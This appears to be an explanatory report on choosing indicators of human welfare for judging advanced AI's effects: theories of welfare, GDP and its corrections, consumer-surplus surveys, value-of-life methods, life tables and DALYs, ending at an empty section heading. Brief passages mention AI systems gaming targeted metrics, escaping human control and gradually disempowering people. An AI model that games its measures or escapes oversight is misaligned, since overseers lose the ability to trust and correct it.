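# Measuring whether advanced AI is going well: which indicators of human welfare to use

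## What a measure of welfare is, and what is asked of it here

A measure of welfare is a statistic that people use to judge how well lives are going. Examples are income per person, life expectancy and average life satisfaction reported in surveys. Governments have collected such figures for decades to guide spending and to compare years or countries. Using them to judge the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) is harder. More than a billion people use AI, and it may come to do much of the work and make many of the decisions that people now handle themselves. The question here is which measures would show whether a country's people are better or worse off because of it.

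Suppose that in ten years a country's income per person is a third higher and its death rate has fallen. People rate their lives about as highly as before, but fewer of them have jobs and they see less of each other. Ministers approve whatever their AI systems recommend because nobody can check the reasoning. An economist who looked only at income would call the decade a success, a survey researcher would report no change, and a political scientist might be alarmed. All three could have accurate data and still disagree, because they differ over what makes a life go well and whether anything else should count.

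The Office for National Statistics' *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) draws on 59 annual and seven quarterly measures that the office publishes. Each is an indicator, a quantity that someone can observe and take as a sign of something harder to observe. More data would not settle how much weight each indicator deserves, because that depends on what it is supposed to be a sign of.

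### Three theories of welfare

Philosophers use "welfare" and "wellbeing" more or less interchangeably for how well a person's life goes for that person. Whether something is good for a person is a separate question from whether it is morally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a gift to charity, which may be morally good without being good for the giver. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), from the research group Happier Lives Institute, classes wealth as an instrumental good, valuable only as a means to something else. Anyone who measures welfare in money therefore needs to explain what the money stands for.

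Most philosophers sort theories of what is good in itself for a person into three families, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a broader classification, but Parfit's is enough to explain why people choose different statistics.

Hedonists hold that welfare consists in the balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, a pleasure counts for more the longer it lasts and the more intense it is. A hedonist wants to know how people feel, ideally from many reports over the day, and treats income, health and freedom as causes of good or bad feeling. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experiences they liked for the rest of their life, such as those of writing a great novel, without their ever knowing they were on it. Nozick thought plugging in would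 be a big mistake, because people want to do things as well as to have the experience of doing them. If that is right, a country of contented people could still be doing badly, and no survey of their feelings would reveal it. Hedonists can answer that people who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it. On this account, valuing real activities for their own sake is a useful habit, and horror at the machine is a by-product of that habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dispute as a stand-off and objects to dismissing hedonism after only a brief discussion of the machine.

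Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. They must actually get it, so the would-be novelist on the machine has missed out. Much of the theory's influence comes from economics. Pleasure and pain are hard to measure and harder to compare between people, so economists turned to preferences, which they could infer from choices and put on a common scale using money. Measures based on what people pay, or would pay, rest on this idea. The theory has a weakness that matters for addictive products. Parfit imagined a free, unlimited drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning. Someone who takes it satisfies an extra desire every day but seems no better off. Statistics on hours of use would count such an AI product as a steady gain.

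A desire theorist can reply that desires about the shape of a whole life should take priority, and that most people would prefer not to become addicts. But a monk who has trained since early childhood may choose to stay because he has no conception of life outside as a cook or a gardener, and his life might well go better if he left. Desire theorists usually respond by asking what people would want if they knew all the facts. Each revision makes the theory more plausible but makes observed choices worse evidence of welfare as the theory defines it, since nobody can observe what a fully informed person would have chosen.

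Life satisfaction, a person's own rating of their life as a whole, doesn't fit neatly into either family. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that many of the psychologists who use it assume some form of hedonism. Other philosophers group it with the desire theories, which seems more accurate, because a person can be tired and anxious for years and still judge that their life is going the way they wanted.

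Objective list theorists hold that some things, commonly including knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Someone who takes this view will want a separate indicator for each good, or measures of what people are really able to do and be. These theorists can also explain what the monk and the person on the machine are missing. But they have difficulty deciding what goes on the list, and critics find it elitist to tell people that something benefits them when they neither like it nor want it. One compromise counts a listed good only when the person also enjoys or wants it.

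For some indicators, the choice of theory hardly matters. An early death usually ends pleasures, frustrates desires and cuts friendships short, so supporters of all three theories can count fewer early deaths as an improvement. They disagree more when people have comfort, satisfied wants or real achievement without the others. AI products could create many such cases, for example by giving someone pleasant company without a friend, or a finished essay without the knowledge gained from writing it.

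### Welfare and power

Power here means people's influence over the decisions and institutions that shape their lives. A person can have high welfare but little power. For example, a woman in a very good residential home may have excellent food, kind staff and company, while someone else decides when she eats, who may visit and what happens to her money.

Suppose a woman loses her say in decisions that affect her. A hedonist has to say that she has lost nothing if she does not mind. A desire theorist would say she has lost something, but only as long as she wants a say. An objective list theorist can count autonomy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the informed and reflective living of one's own life, as a good in itself, and then she is worse off whatever she feels about it. But autonomy in this sense covers only part of what she could lose, because a person can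 run their own household exactly as they like and still have no influence over law, taxes or war.

Welfarists, who think that only welfare matters in the end, still have a reason to track power separately. People who cannot change decisions cannot protect themselves if whoever makes the decisions, human or machine, stops looking after them, and an indicator of this year's welfare does not measure that danger. Those who reject welfarism can add that a loss of self-government is bad in itself. For whole societies, the counterpart of the residential home is what AI researchers call gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as AI systems take over the roles that made people necessary.

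### What AI could change

*The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) is the widest survey of expectations. It reviews 1,291 studies, 768 of them on human wellbeing. Of those 768, 44% portray AI as beneficial and 46% as harmful, though these proportions differ greatly between areas of life.

Researchers are most hopeful about income and health, where 55% and 51% of studies are positive. AI can improve diagnosis, treatment and surgery, especially when it works alongside clinicians. Forecasts of economic growth range from negligible to potentially unbounded, and most studies of how income would be distributed predict a shift from workers to the owners of capital. At work, AI can take over repetitive tasks, but it can also displace people or help employers monitor them more closely, and 48% of studies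 of employment are negative.

Researchers have studied relationships and knowledge much less. Chatbots offer emotional support to people who might otherwise have none, but heavy use may leave people dependent and isolated. Personalised teaching may help students learn, but relying on a language model may give them less practice in thinking. Research on security is the most negative. Studies of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or future, cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, autonomous weapons and AI systems that escape human control, and 65% of them are negative. As for political influence, AI can help large groups find common ground, but it can also spread misinformation, extend surveillance and concentrate power in a few firms and governments. Luna Carmeno and colleagues classify the concentration of power under "social cohesion", as a component of wellbeing. This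 common classification makes a loss of power easy to overlook when trust and community life remain strong.

These percentages describe what authors expect and are weak evidence about what has happened. More than half of the wellbeing studies are conceptual, and only 28% are quantitative. The main searches stopped at the end of 2024, so most of the studies concern systems far weaker than the ones people use now. The review is more useful for deciding which parts of life an indicator should cover.

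### Six tests for an indicator

Alkire, Evans and Foster (2025) propose eight criteria for some components of a United Nations framework for measuring progress beyond GDP (gross domestic product, the market value of what a country produces in a period). This report also judges indicators against stated criteria, but measuring whether advanced AI is going well requires a somewhat different set.

1. Does the measure track what matters? It should rise when lives improve on some defensible theory of welfare, and fall when they get worse. GDP fails in quite ordinary cases. Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon (2026), in *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP*, point out that it rises when someone cleans up an oil spill and does not rise when a parent cares for a child.

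2. Does it cover everyone? An average can go up while most people lose. Household surveys usually leave out people in prisons and care homes. Many of the people who label data for AI companies do precarious, badly paid work in poorer countries, so the harm may fall outside the country whose statistics record the benefit. Only 1% of the wellbeing studies in the review looked at effects that arise from producing and running AI systems.

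3. Does it move when AI's effects are real? An indicator can stay flat while AI changes people's lives, and it can move for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Zhao and colleagues (2024), whose study of 137 countries Luna Carmeno and colleagues describe as the first empirical work on AI and subjective wellbeing, found lower wellbeing where AI adoption was higher. Taken alone, a correlation of that kind leaves open whether AI was the cause.

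4. Does it move in time? AI systems now improve within months, and many official statistics appear once a year. A late figure can still help historians. It does little for a government that has to decide whether to slow something down while it still can.

5. Does it resist gaming? Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to lose its worth once it becomes a target. Governments and companies have always had reasons to flatter their own figures, and AI systems trained to raise a number may find ways of doing so that nobody intended.

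6. Does it fall when people lose power? In the residential home, a survey of comfort would give a high score. An indicator can fail this test and still be a good indicator of welfare, but then something else has to register the loss.

The sixth test is the most open to dispute. A hedonist could consistently call it irrelevant to welfare. It belongs with the others because the question is whether AI is going well for people, and someone whose comfort depends on another's discretion has less assurance of keeping it than someone who can object and be heard.

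### How GDP came to stand for progress

GDP grew out of efforts to measure national income during the Great Depression. In 1932, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), Senator Robert La Follette directed officials to report on US national income because Congress lacked the data to plan a recovery. The economist Simon Kuznets led the work, and the Senate received the US Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* in January 1934. Kuznets left out unpaid work in the family and illegal trade. In passages that Policy Research in Macroeconomics' *GDP* reproduces, he complained of readers who took a 30 percent fall in national income to mean a corresponding fall in welfare. The welfare of a nation, he told Congress, "can, therefore, scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". He later wanted accounts that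 would subtract harmful items, including all spending on arms. In the economist Diane Coyle's view, quoted in *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets*, he lost that argument because welfare was "a peacetime luxury" and war was coming. Governments needed to know what their economies could produce. After 1944 total output became the main tool for comparing economies, and its growth came to be treated as a measure of national success. The best-known official challenge to GDP began in January 2008, when the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, asked the economist Joseph Stiglitz to chair a commission on better measures. The Stiglitz-Sen-Fitoussi report followed in September 2009. According to INSEE's *Two years after the Stiglitz-Sen-Fitoussi report*, the commission recommended adding measures of quality of life, inequality and wellbeing, and taking more account of the environment. In May 2026 a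 UN expert group proposed 31 indicators to complement GDP, as the EfD Initiative's *Beyond GDP* reports. The Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* judges that GDP is still the number governments watch most closely.

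## The case for money measures: GDP, its corrections and the value of a life

Governments still start with money despite Kuznets's warning, and they have good reasons. Someone who spends $20 a month on an AI subscription gives up whatever else the $20 would have bought, so the purchase is better evidence of what they want than a survey answer, which requires them to give up nothing. Desire theorists have the most reason to trust this evidence, but hedonists and objective list theorists can use it too if they assume that people mostly buy things that make their lives better.

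Money also puts unlike things on one scale. Suppose an AI system for managing traffic would cost a country $1 billion a year and prevent 100 deaths. Figures for GDP and road deaths alone would not tell a minister whether to buy it. Economists make the comparison using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more worker in every 10,000, the VSL is $1,000 divided by 1/10,000, or $10 million. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for 2025. At that value, preventing 100 deaths is worth $1.42 billion, so the minister should buy the system. Any decision about the system implies some value for those lives. Using the VSL makes that value explicit, though the minister may still think the figure too low or find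 the exercise distasteful.

Another advantage of GDP is that statisticians almost everywhere compile it by similar rules. The Cato Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, points out that people in countries with higher GDP per person live longer, lose fewer children in infancy and get more schooling and leisure. This is partly because richer societies can afford hospitals, clean water and time off. *Beyond GDP? Welfare across Countries and Time* (Jones and Klenow, 2010, revised 2015) develops a broader measure intended to improve on GDP, and finds that it has a correlation of 0.98 with GDP per person across countries.

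Most of the things GDP leaves out have risen along with it, so a critic of GDP has to show that AI could end that correlation, not just list the omissions.

### What GDP misses about AI

The most obvious gap in GDP is free services. GDP includes what customers pay, and most chatbot users pay nothing. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) cites figures for May 2025 showing that about 15.5 million of ChatGPT's roughly 400 million weekly users, or one in 25, had a standard paid subscription. Household consumption in the national accounts leaves out whatever the others got from it. Firms also receive AI inside search engines, coding platforms and office software, so statisticians cannot easily tell which industries depend on it. Free search engines and social media raised the same problem years ago, but it matters more if AI comes to provide advice, teaching and company that people used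 to pay for.

Quality change is harder to handle. To measure growth in real output, statisticians divide spending by a price index, which ought to fall if a product improves while its price stays the same. Adjusting for quality works tolerably for cars, whose features are fairly stable and easy to list. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) tried it for AI in *Measuring the AI Economy*. They tracked the price per token, the fragment of a word by which AI companies charge, of the cheapest model available at each level of performance on standard tests. That price fell by about 97% a year. Answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of a whole answer fell less, but a dollar still bought about 16 times as much AI output each year as the year before. In official statistics, a quality-adjusted price fall of 20–30% a year counts as exceptional.

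US spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, or a little over 140% a year. But Korinek and McKelvey estimate that output grew by more than 2,000% a year when it is adjusted for quality and includes the training of new models.

That figure measures how much AI the industry produced, which is different from how much people benefited from it. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) points out that extra speed and power may be worth a lot to users up to some level and much less beyond it. Someone who wants help with a simple tax form gains nothing from a model's ability to solve research problems as well. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain, and observe that traditional statistics so far show little of AI except investment in data centres. GDP therefore captures the cost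 of building AI much better than any benefit people get from it.

Free services and unmeasured quality make GDP grow too slowly, but "output-saving" changes can make it fall while people become better off. Coyle and Poquiz take the term from the economists Charles Hulten and Leonard Nakamura, and give medical triage and legal services as examples. Suppose 10,000 people with minor symptoms each pay $100 to see a doctor, who tells them to rest. Then a free chatbot starts giving the same advice just as reliably. The patients are as healthy as before and have each saved a journey and $100, but the health service's recorded output has fallen by $1 million. In time the patients will spend the money on something else and the doctors will treat other people, so total output may recover, as Coyle and Poquiz acknowledge.

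A similar problem arises in public services. Statisticians often measure the output of a school or welfare office by what it costs to run, so if AI lets the office do the same work with half the staff, its recorded output may shrink. Work can also leave the market. When someone uses an AI model to write a contract that a solicitor would have written, a paid service becomes unpaid household work, which GDP has excluded since Kuznets.

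Recorded output would fall in the same way if the chatbot's advice were bad, or if people had stopped seeing doctors because they could no longer afford them. Telling these cases apart requires data on outcomes, such as how many patients recovered and how long they waited. Coyle and Poquiz want statistical agencies to collect more of this data, along with regular surveys of how people use their time. Most of it isn't measured in money, so they are conceding a point to critics of money measures. Economists have also proposed corrections that are still expressed in money.

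### What people would need to be paid to go without AI

Consumer surplus is what people would pay for a good, less what they do pay. If someone would pay $30 a month for a chatbot that is free, their surplus is $30 a month, and household spending on it is zero. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018) argued that changes in surplus measure changes in wellbeing more directly than GDP does, but had been difficult to measure in practice. They proposed measuring them by offering very large numbers of people money to give up goods. In the experiments that Brynjolfsson (2025) describes, people who accepted an offer risked actually losing the good. This work led to a measure called GDP-B, where the B stands for benefits.

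Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied the approach to chatbots. They surveyed about 1,500 American users in July 2025 and about 1,900 in March 2026, and asked whether each would give up every AI tool of this kind for a month in return for a sum of money. Each person saw one sum, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500. The share of people who refuse each sum gives a demand curve. They fitted a smooth curve to those shares and took the area under it, up to $500, as the average user's valuation. People who give up a paid subscription also save its price and can be expected to allow for that in their answer, so the valuation is already net of what they pay.

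The average valuation was $98 a month in 2025 and $124.50 in 2026. Multiplying the 2026 figure by 115 million adult users and 12 months gives a surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in 2025. For comparison, consumers worldwide spent an estimated $14.2 billion on generative AI tools in 2025. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the surplus at $183 billion by July 2026. Between March and July, the number of users kept growing while the average valuation fell slightly.

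The distribution behind these averages is very lopsided. The median user in March 2026 would have given up AI for a month for about $11, while 12% of respondents turned down $500. In an earlier survey that Collis presented, 44% of users would have given it up for a month for $1. If 12% of users value access at $500 or more, and the calculation counts each of them at exactly $500, they account for about $60 of the $124.50 average. The total therefore depends heavily on a small group of users who value AI highly and on where the researchers put the cap.

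Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the cap makes their estimate too low, which is probably right for people who depend on AI for their work. But the offers in both surveys were hypothetical, so someone who doubted that any money would arrive, or who just disliked the question, could refuse $500 without losing anything. The researchers reply that any such bias is probably present in both surveys, so the change between them is more informative than the estimate from either survey. That defence is reasonable, and the change is mostly what matters to someone following AI's effects over time.

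More seriously, the amount people would have to be paid to go without something may differ from the good it does them. A person who can no longer write a letter without a chatbot will ask for more money to give it up than one who can, so valuations could rise because people have lost a skill. People addicted to Parfit's drug would also demand a high payment to give it up. A student whose classmates all use AI might demand a lot of money to be the only one without it, but still prefer that none of them had it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their study is not a full analysis of welfare and leaves out effects such as addiction and losing or gaining expertise.

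GDP-B corrects much of the error from counting free services as worth zero. It could include the gain to the patients in the triage example, if they thought of it when they answered. But it cannot measure what happened in the rest of their lives, such as whether they lost their jobs or will die sooner.

### Comparing whole lives

Jones and Klenow imagine a person who will spend their whole life in one country without knowing how rich they will be, how much they will work or how long they will live. France's consumption-equivalent welfare, λ, is the factor by which we would have to multiply consumption in the United States to make that person indifferent between a random life there and a random life in France.

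In the simplest version of their model, the value of one year of life is

u = ū + log c + v(ℓ) − ½σ²

where c is average consumption, v(ℓ) is the value of time not spent in paid work, and σ² is the variance of the logarithm of consumption, a measure of inequality. The constant ū sets how much better it is to be alive than dead. Because consumption enters as a logarithm, a 10% rise is worth the same to everyone, so an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. That is why inequality lowers the total. Multiplying u by life expectancy, e, gives the value of a lifetime. Setting the two countries' lifetimes equal, with a prime on the American figures, then gives

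log λ = ((e − e′)/e′) × u + (log c − log c′) + (v(ℓ) − v(ℓ′)) − ½(σ² − σ′²)

The four terms are the contributions of life expectancy, consumption, leisure and inequality. The life expectancy term is multiplied by u because someone who loses a year of life loses everything in it. A country where people live 4% longer therefore gains more than 4% in welfare.

In the mid-2000s, France's GDP per person was 67% of the American figure, and its consumption per person, including what the government provides, was only 60%, but France did better on all the other terms in the comparison.

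| | France | United States | Effect on France's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person (US = 100) | 60 | 100 | starts at 60 |
| Life expectancy at birth | 80 years | 77 years | about +10 |
| Hours worked per person per year | 535 | 877 | about +10 |
| Inequality (standard deviation of log consumption) | 0.42 | 0.54 | about +10 |
| Consumption-equivalent welfare | 92 | 100 | |

The contributions in the last column come from detailed household surveys, and the simple formula only approximates them. For inequality, it gives ½(0.54² − 0.42²), or about 6%. Either way, a 40% gap in consumption shrinks to an 8% gap in welfare. Extra free time is part of what makes French lives go nearly as well as American ones, though an economist who looked only at GDP might blame the French for working too little.

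In other countries, welfare is lower or grows more slowly than income. Microeconomic Insights' *Growth and well-being* describes two cases that bear on AI. Singapore's income was 117% of the American level, but its welfare was only 57%, because people worked long hours and consumed less than half of what the country produced. A country that put much of its income into data centres could similarly have a high GDP but little for its people to enjoy yet. In Botswana, income grew by 6.27% a year between 1980 and 2007, while AIDS cut life expectancy from 60.5 years to 52.1. Welfare grew by only 2.94% a year, and the shorter lives accounted for 1.1 percentage points of the difference. The measure can therefore reflect a catastrophe during a boom, but because it uses current death rates, it would not reflect a growing chance of some future disaster.

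The model treats all time outside paid work as leisure or work at home, so someone who loses a job to an AI system gains on the leisure term. If benefits or savings keep their consumption steady, the formula will count the loss as an improvement. That may be correct for a person who hated the job, but it will be wrong for many people. Jones and Klenow also leave out illness, the natural environment, public safety and political freedom. In their main version, the weight on a year of life depends on how well people in that country live. In the poorest countries u is small, so dying at 50 instead of 80 makes little difference to measured welfare, a result that Jones and Klenow call extreme. Using the American value of u instead makes those countries look considerably worse off. Anyone measuring whether AI was helping people in poor countries live longer would have good reason to prefer that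 version.

### Food and string quartets

Better data would fix many of these faults, but Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, thinks real GDP has a flaw that better data cannot fix. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) illustrates it with an economy that produces only food. Food output grows by 5% a year, so real GDP does too. Then somebody invents the string quartet. Once the number of performances is substantial, it grows by 1% a year. People have just as much food as they would have had without the invention, and now they also have music, so they are better off.

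Real GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of all goods, weighted by each good's share of spending. Suppose food output grows by 5% a year and music by 1%. When half of spending goes on music, GDP grows by 3%. But people can get only so much pleasure from a day's food, so as food becomes abundant they spend more of their money on music, and GDP growth falls towards 1%. In a world without music, GDP keeps growing at 5%. Over a century, 5% growth multiplies output about 130 times, while 1% growth multiplies it not quite three times. The world without music therefore eventually has vastly higher GDP, even though everyone in it is worse off.

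This happens because people spend their money in different proportions as they get richer. If everyone had the same tastes and always divided each extra dollar in the same way, real GDP would not have this problem and GDP-B would fully correct for new goods, but people's tastes are not like that. Jones and Klenow's index has the same weakness because it uses real consumption to measure growth over time.

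Trammell accepts that GDP tracks other good things well. A person about to land in a random country should hope for one with high GDP, and someone about to land in a random decade of the past should usually hope for a richer one. But whether AI has made a country better off is a question about different technological paths for the same country, so the correlations that reassure the Cato Institute do not settle it. Trammell argues that, of two possible futures for a country in 2046, it would often be right to hope for the one in which GDP had grown more slowly, because it might be the one with more new kinds of goods.

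AI could both make old goods cheaper and invent new ones, as in the example. Trammell thinks machines will probably take over all production eventually, but he gives about even odds that GDP growth will never exceed ten times its present rate, partly because spending may keep shifting to whatever is still scarce. These are one economist's guesses, and his range is extremely wide. Still, they are a reason not to treat modest GDP growth as proof that AI has changed little.

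### Inferring welfare from the value of a life

*When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) proposes a way round the problem without a list of goods. It opens with Nathan Rothschild, the richest man in the world in the 1830s, who died at 58 of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today. More of the goods available in 1836 would not have helped him. He needed something that money could not yet buy. The paper argues that people reveal the value of changes in what money can buy when they decide how much to pay to stay alive.

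Let W be a person's lifetime utility, meaning how much better the rest of their life is than dying now. Let m be the marginal utility of consumption, the extra utility they get from spending one more dollar. A person who accepts an additional 1 in 10,000 risk of death gives up W/10,000. If x dollars are just enough to compensate them, then m × x = W/10,000. The VSL is x divided by the risk, so

VSL = W / m

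and therefore W = VSL × m. A person will pay a great deal for safety if their life is very good, or if they are so rich that a dollar hardly matters to them. To learn about W, an economist has to separate the two.

Nobody can observe m directly, but saving reveals how fast it changes. Someone who saves a dollar gets it back a year later with interest at the rate i. They also care a little less about next year than about this one, by a rate of time preference ρ. If they are content with how much they save, they must expect the value of a dollar to fall by i − ρ over the year. If they expected it to fall more slowly they would save more, and if faster, less. So m grows at ρ − i, which is usually negative. Putting the pieces together,

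growth of W = growth of VSL + ρ − i

The derivation assumes that savers can buy annuities that pay a higher return in exchange for the balance left at death, so the risk of death cancels out. It assumes almost nothing about what people enjoy, so new goods, better goods, cleaner air and political freedom all count to the extent that they make people value their lives more. It also needs no price index, because inflation raises the VSL in dollars and the interest rate offsets that increase.

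Trammell and Jones estimate that the VSL in the United States grew by 6.0% a year from 1940 to 2024. They combine estimates from census data on pay and workplace deaths between 1940 and 1980 with the Department of Transportation's figure of $13.7 million for 2024. They set ρ at 1%. Their interest rate is 4.7%, which is the return on Treasury bills (short-term loans to the US government) plus one percentage point, added because investors accept a low return on bills for their convenience. Lifetime utility then grew by 6.0 + 1 − 4.7 = 2.3% a year, or about sevenfold over 84 years. The usual method, which applies a fixed utility function to growth in real consumption, gives roughly a doubling.

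The sevenfold figure comes from slides dated March 2026. The slides also show a 5.1-fold gain if the VSL rises in proportion to income. In the abstract of the final paper, dated June 2026, Trammell and Jones report only that lifetime utility "may have risen by more than a factor of five", which is consistent with both figures.

### How far to trust the result

The result is fragile because it depends on the difference between two large growth rates. Each extra point on the interest rate lowers annual growth by a point, which divides the total gain over 84 years by about 2.3. In the version that ties the VSL to income, the gain is nearly twelvefold if the right interest rate is the Treasury bill rate, 5.1-fold if it is one point higher, and 2.2-fold if it is two points higher. At three points higher there is no gain. At four, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940, a case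 the final paper gives in its abstract. With the other series, the same assumption gives growth of 2.3 − 3 = −0.7% a year, and a fall of just over 40%.

Four points is not an absurd choice, because the returns that people demand on shares have long been far above those on Treasury bills, and economists do not agree about why. If savers held bills mainly out of fear, bill rates would be a poor guide to how the value of a dollar was changing on average. In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell addresses this objection by supposing that young Americans could have earned about 7% a year with no risk, far more than they really could. He finds that their lifetime utility would still have risen by 61% between 1940 and 1980, compared with 46% by a generous version of the usual method. He concedes that people may have saved for decades against another Great Depression that never came. In that case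 the value of a dollar fell faster than they expected, and the formula overstates the gain, though he thinks the error would have to be extreme to explain the whole gap.

This reply covers only the years to 1980, and the gain also ends there. In the slides, lifetime utility grows by 10.1% a year in the 1940s and 7.4% a year in the 1960s, then shrinks by 0.5% a year from 1980 to 2024. Taken literally, this means Americans had better lives ahead of them in 1980 than they do now, despite the internet, safer cars and much better medicine. That could be true, but it is at least as likely that joining the old census estimates to the modern official figure has distorted the trend. The census estimates that Trammell used for his own calculation cover men aged 18 to 30, while the official figure doesn't distinguish people by age or sex. Anyone who cites the sevenfold gain as proof that technology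 has made life much better should also mention that the same series shows no gain since 1980.

Even when economists measure the VSL well, a rise in it may not mean that people enjoy life more. W is the gap between living and dying as people see it, and it can also widen because dying seems worse. In the final paper, as quoted in Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, Trammell and Jones grant that people may have become more averse to death for reasons unrelated to how enjoyable life is, such as losing their belief in heaven or wanting to stay alive for the sake of others. People may also have come to think that dangerous jobs are more dangerous than they used to believe. Trammell treats the fast growth of the VSL as a little evidence for each of these explanations and for rising utility, since the difference from the usual estimate is too big for any one of them to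 explain easily. The final paper calls the calculation "just suggestive".

Comparisons between age groups also call for care. *Wellbeing measures of mortality risks* (Viscusi, 2020) reports that the VSL peaks in middle age and then declines, much as consumption does, whereas reported happiness is lowest in middle age. Trammell and Jones's formula accounts for part of this, since middle-aged people tend to have more money and a dollar may mean less to them. But an unadjusted VSL does not measure how good a person's life is, and it would rank richer people above poorer ones.

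The method has an advantage over the other money measures for AI because W covers the whole of the life that people expect. It could rise if a cure for dementia arrived, and fall if people came to believe that AI would kill them or leave them helpless. But it can register only the dangers that people foresee, so it may miss a gradual loss of power. The official VSL is also a poor guide to yearly changes, because the US Department of Transportation takes a value it settled on in 2013 and updates it only for prices and real incomes. If AI made American lives far better or far worse without changing incomes, that figure would not move. To use the formula, a government would have to pay for new estimates by a consistent method every few years. Many existing estimates come from the extra pay that workers ask for in dangerous jobs, so if machines took over mining and construction, economists would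 have to rely more on other choices, such as what people pay for safer cars.

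## The case for counting deaths and healthy years

Trammell and Jones infer how good life is from what people will pay to stay alive. A government can also count how many people die and at what ages, which requires no interest rate and no theory of why people save. In *Mortality as an Indicator of Economic Success and Failure* (1998), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that death rates are a good test of how well an economy serves its people.

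One reason to count deaths is that almost everything people value requires them to be alive, so supporters of all three theories of welfare can agree that early deaths are bad. Deaths are also easier to define than most things statisticians count. A death in 2026 is the same kind of event as one in 1950, whereas what counts as a job or a "similar" computer changes from decade to decade. Most governments register deaths or estimate them from surveys, though some misreport them.

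Death rates also reflect things that average income hides. According to Sen, who lives and who dies depends partly on health care and insurance, basic education, order in the cities, and access to modern medical knowledge in the countryside. Money helps with all of these, but a country can grow richer while its government neglects them. Suppose AI makes one person in every 100 a hundred times richer and does nothing for the other 99. Average income almost doubles. The richer person cannot live a hundred times as long, so average length of life hardly changes, and it falls if some of the 99 lose their health insurance along with their jobs. Death rates can also reveal inequality inside a household. A brother and sister have the same family income, but if their parents take only the boy to a doctor, more girls will die.

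All this makes mortality a useful check on a boom. Soviet death rates, for example, rose while official output was still growing.

### How to calculate life expectancy

Raw death counts go up when a population gets older, even if nobody's health has changed. Statisticians therefore use a life table to work out how long newborns would live on average if they faced this year's death rate at each age. Real tables usually have a row for every year of age. The invented one below uses 20-year periods and assumes that people who die in a period die halfway through it.

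| Age | Chance of dying in the period | Alive at the start | Years lived | Average health (1 = full) | Healthy years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 10% | 1,000 | 19,000 | 0.95 | 18,050 |
| 20–39 | 10% | 900 | 17,100 | 0.90 | 15,390 |
| 40–59 | 20% | 810 | 14,580 | 0.85 | 12,393 |
| 60–79 | 50% | 648 | 9,720 | 0.70 | 6,804 |
| 80–99 | 100% | 324 | 3,240 | 0.50 | 1,620 |
| Total | | | 63,640 | | 54,257 |

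In the first row, 900 people live through all 20 years and 100 people live for ten, for a total of 19,000 years. Adding up the rows and dividing by 1,000 gives 63.6 years. This is period life expectancy at birth, the figure that newspapers usually report.

Life expectancy summarizes this year's risks of death and doesn't predict how long today's babies will live. The row for ages 60 to 79 uses deaths among people who are that old now, and today's babies won't reach those ages for another 60 years. If a new treatment halved the risk in that row before then, they would live for 66.9 years on average, compared with the 63.6 in this year's table. A temporary rise in deaths can also make the figure too low. If a war doubled the risks at every age below 80 for a single year, that year's table would give a life expectancy of 46.5, because the calculation treats the war as if it lasted a century.

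Period life expectancy therefore responds strongly to whatever is killing people now. It doesn't reflect dangers that haven't killed anyone yet, and neither does Jones and Klenow's measure, which relies on it.

### Counting illness as well as death

Many of the effects people expect from AI would make people healthier or sicker without changing when they die. Health economists account for such effects by weighting each year of life by how healthy the person is during it.

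A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year in full health, or a longer time in worse health. A treatment that raises someone's health from 0.6 to 0.8 for ten years produces 2 QALYs. Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) measure losses, so a lower number is better:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

Years of life lost are the number of deaths multiplied by the years each person had left. Years lived with disability are the number of people with a condition, multiplied by how long they have it and by a disability weight. The weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as being dead. Healthy life expectancy also adjusts for health, by multiplying the years in each row of a life table by people's average health. In the invented country, this gives a total of 54,257 healthy years, so healthy life expectancy is 54.3.

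The best-known disability weights come from the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates the harm done by hundreds of conditions around the world. *Global Burden of Mental, Neurological, and Substance Use Disorders* explains the method. Members of the public read descriptions of two randomly chosen health states and say which one they consider healthier. The more evenly people split, the closer the researchers take the two states to be. These answers put the states in order, but to place them between 0 and 1, the researchers also ask people to compare the overall benefit of programmes that save lives with that of programmes that prevent disease.

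Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015), in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, found that people gave almost the same answers whether the question described a condition as temporary or chronic. But the weights were sensitive to other details in how the researchers described each health state. This is a weakness, because a few words in a questionnaire can change the measured burden of a disease that millions of people have.

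### When deaths and DALYs disagree

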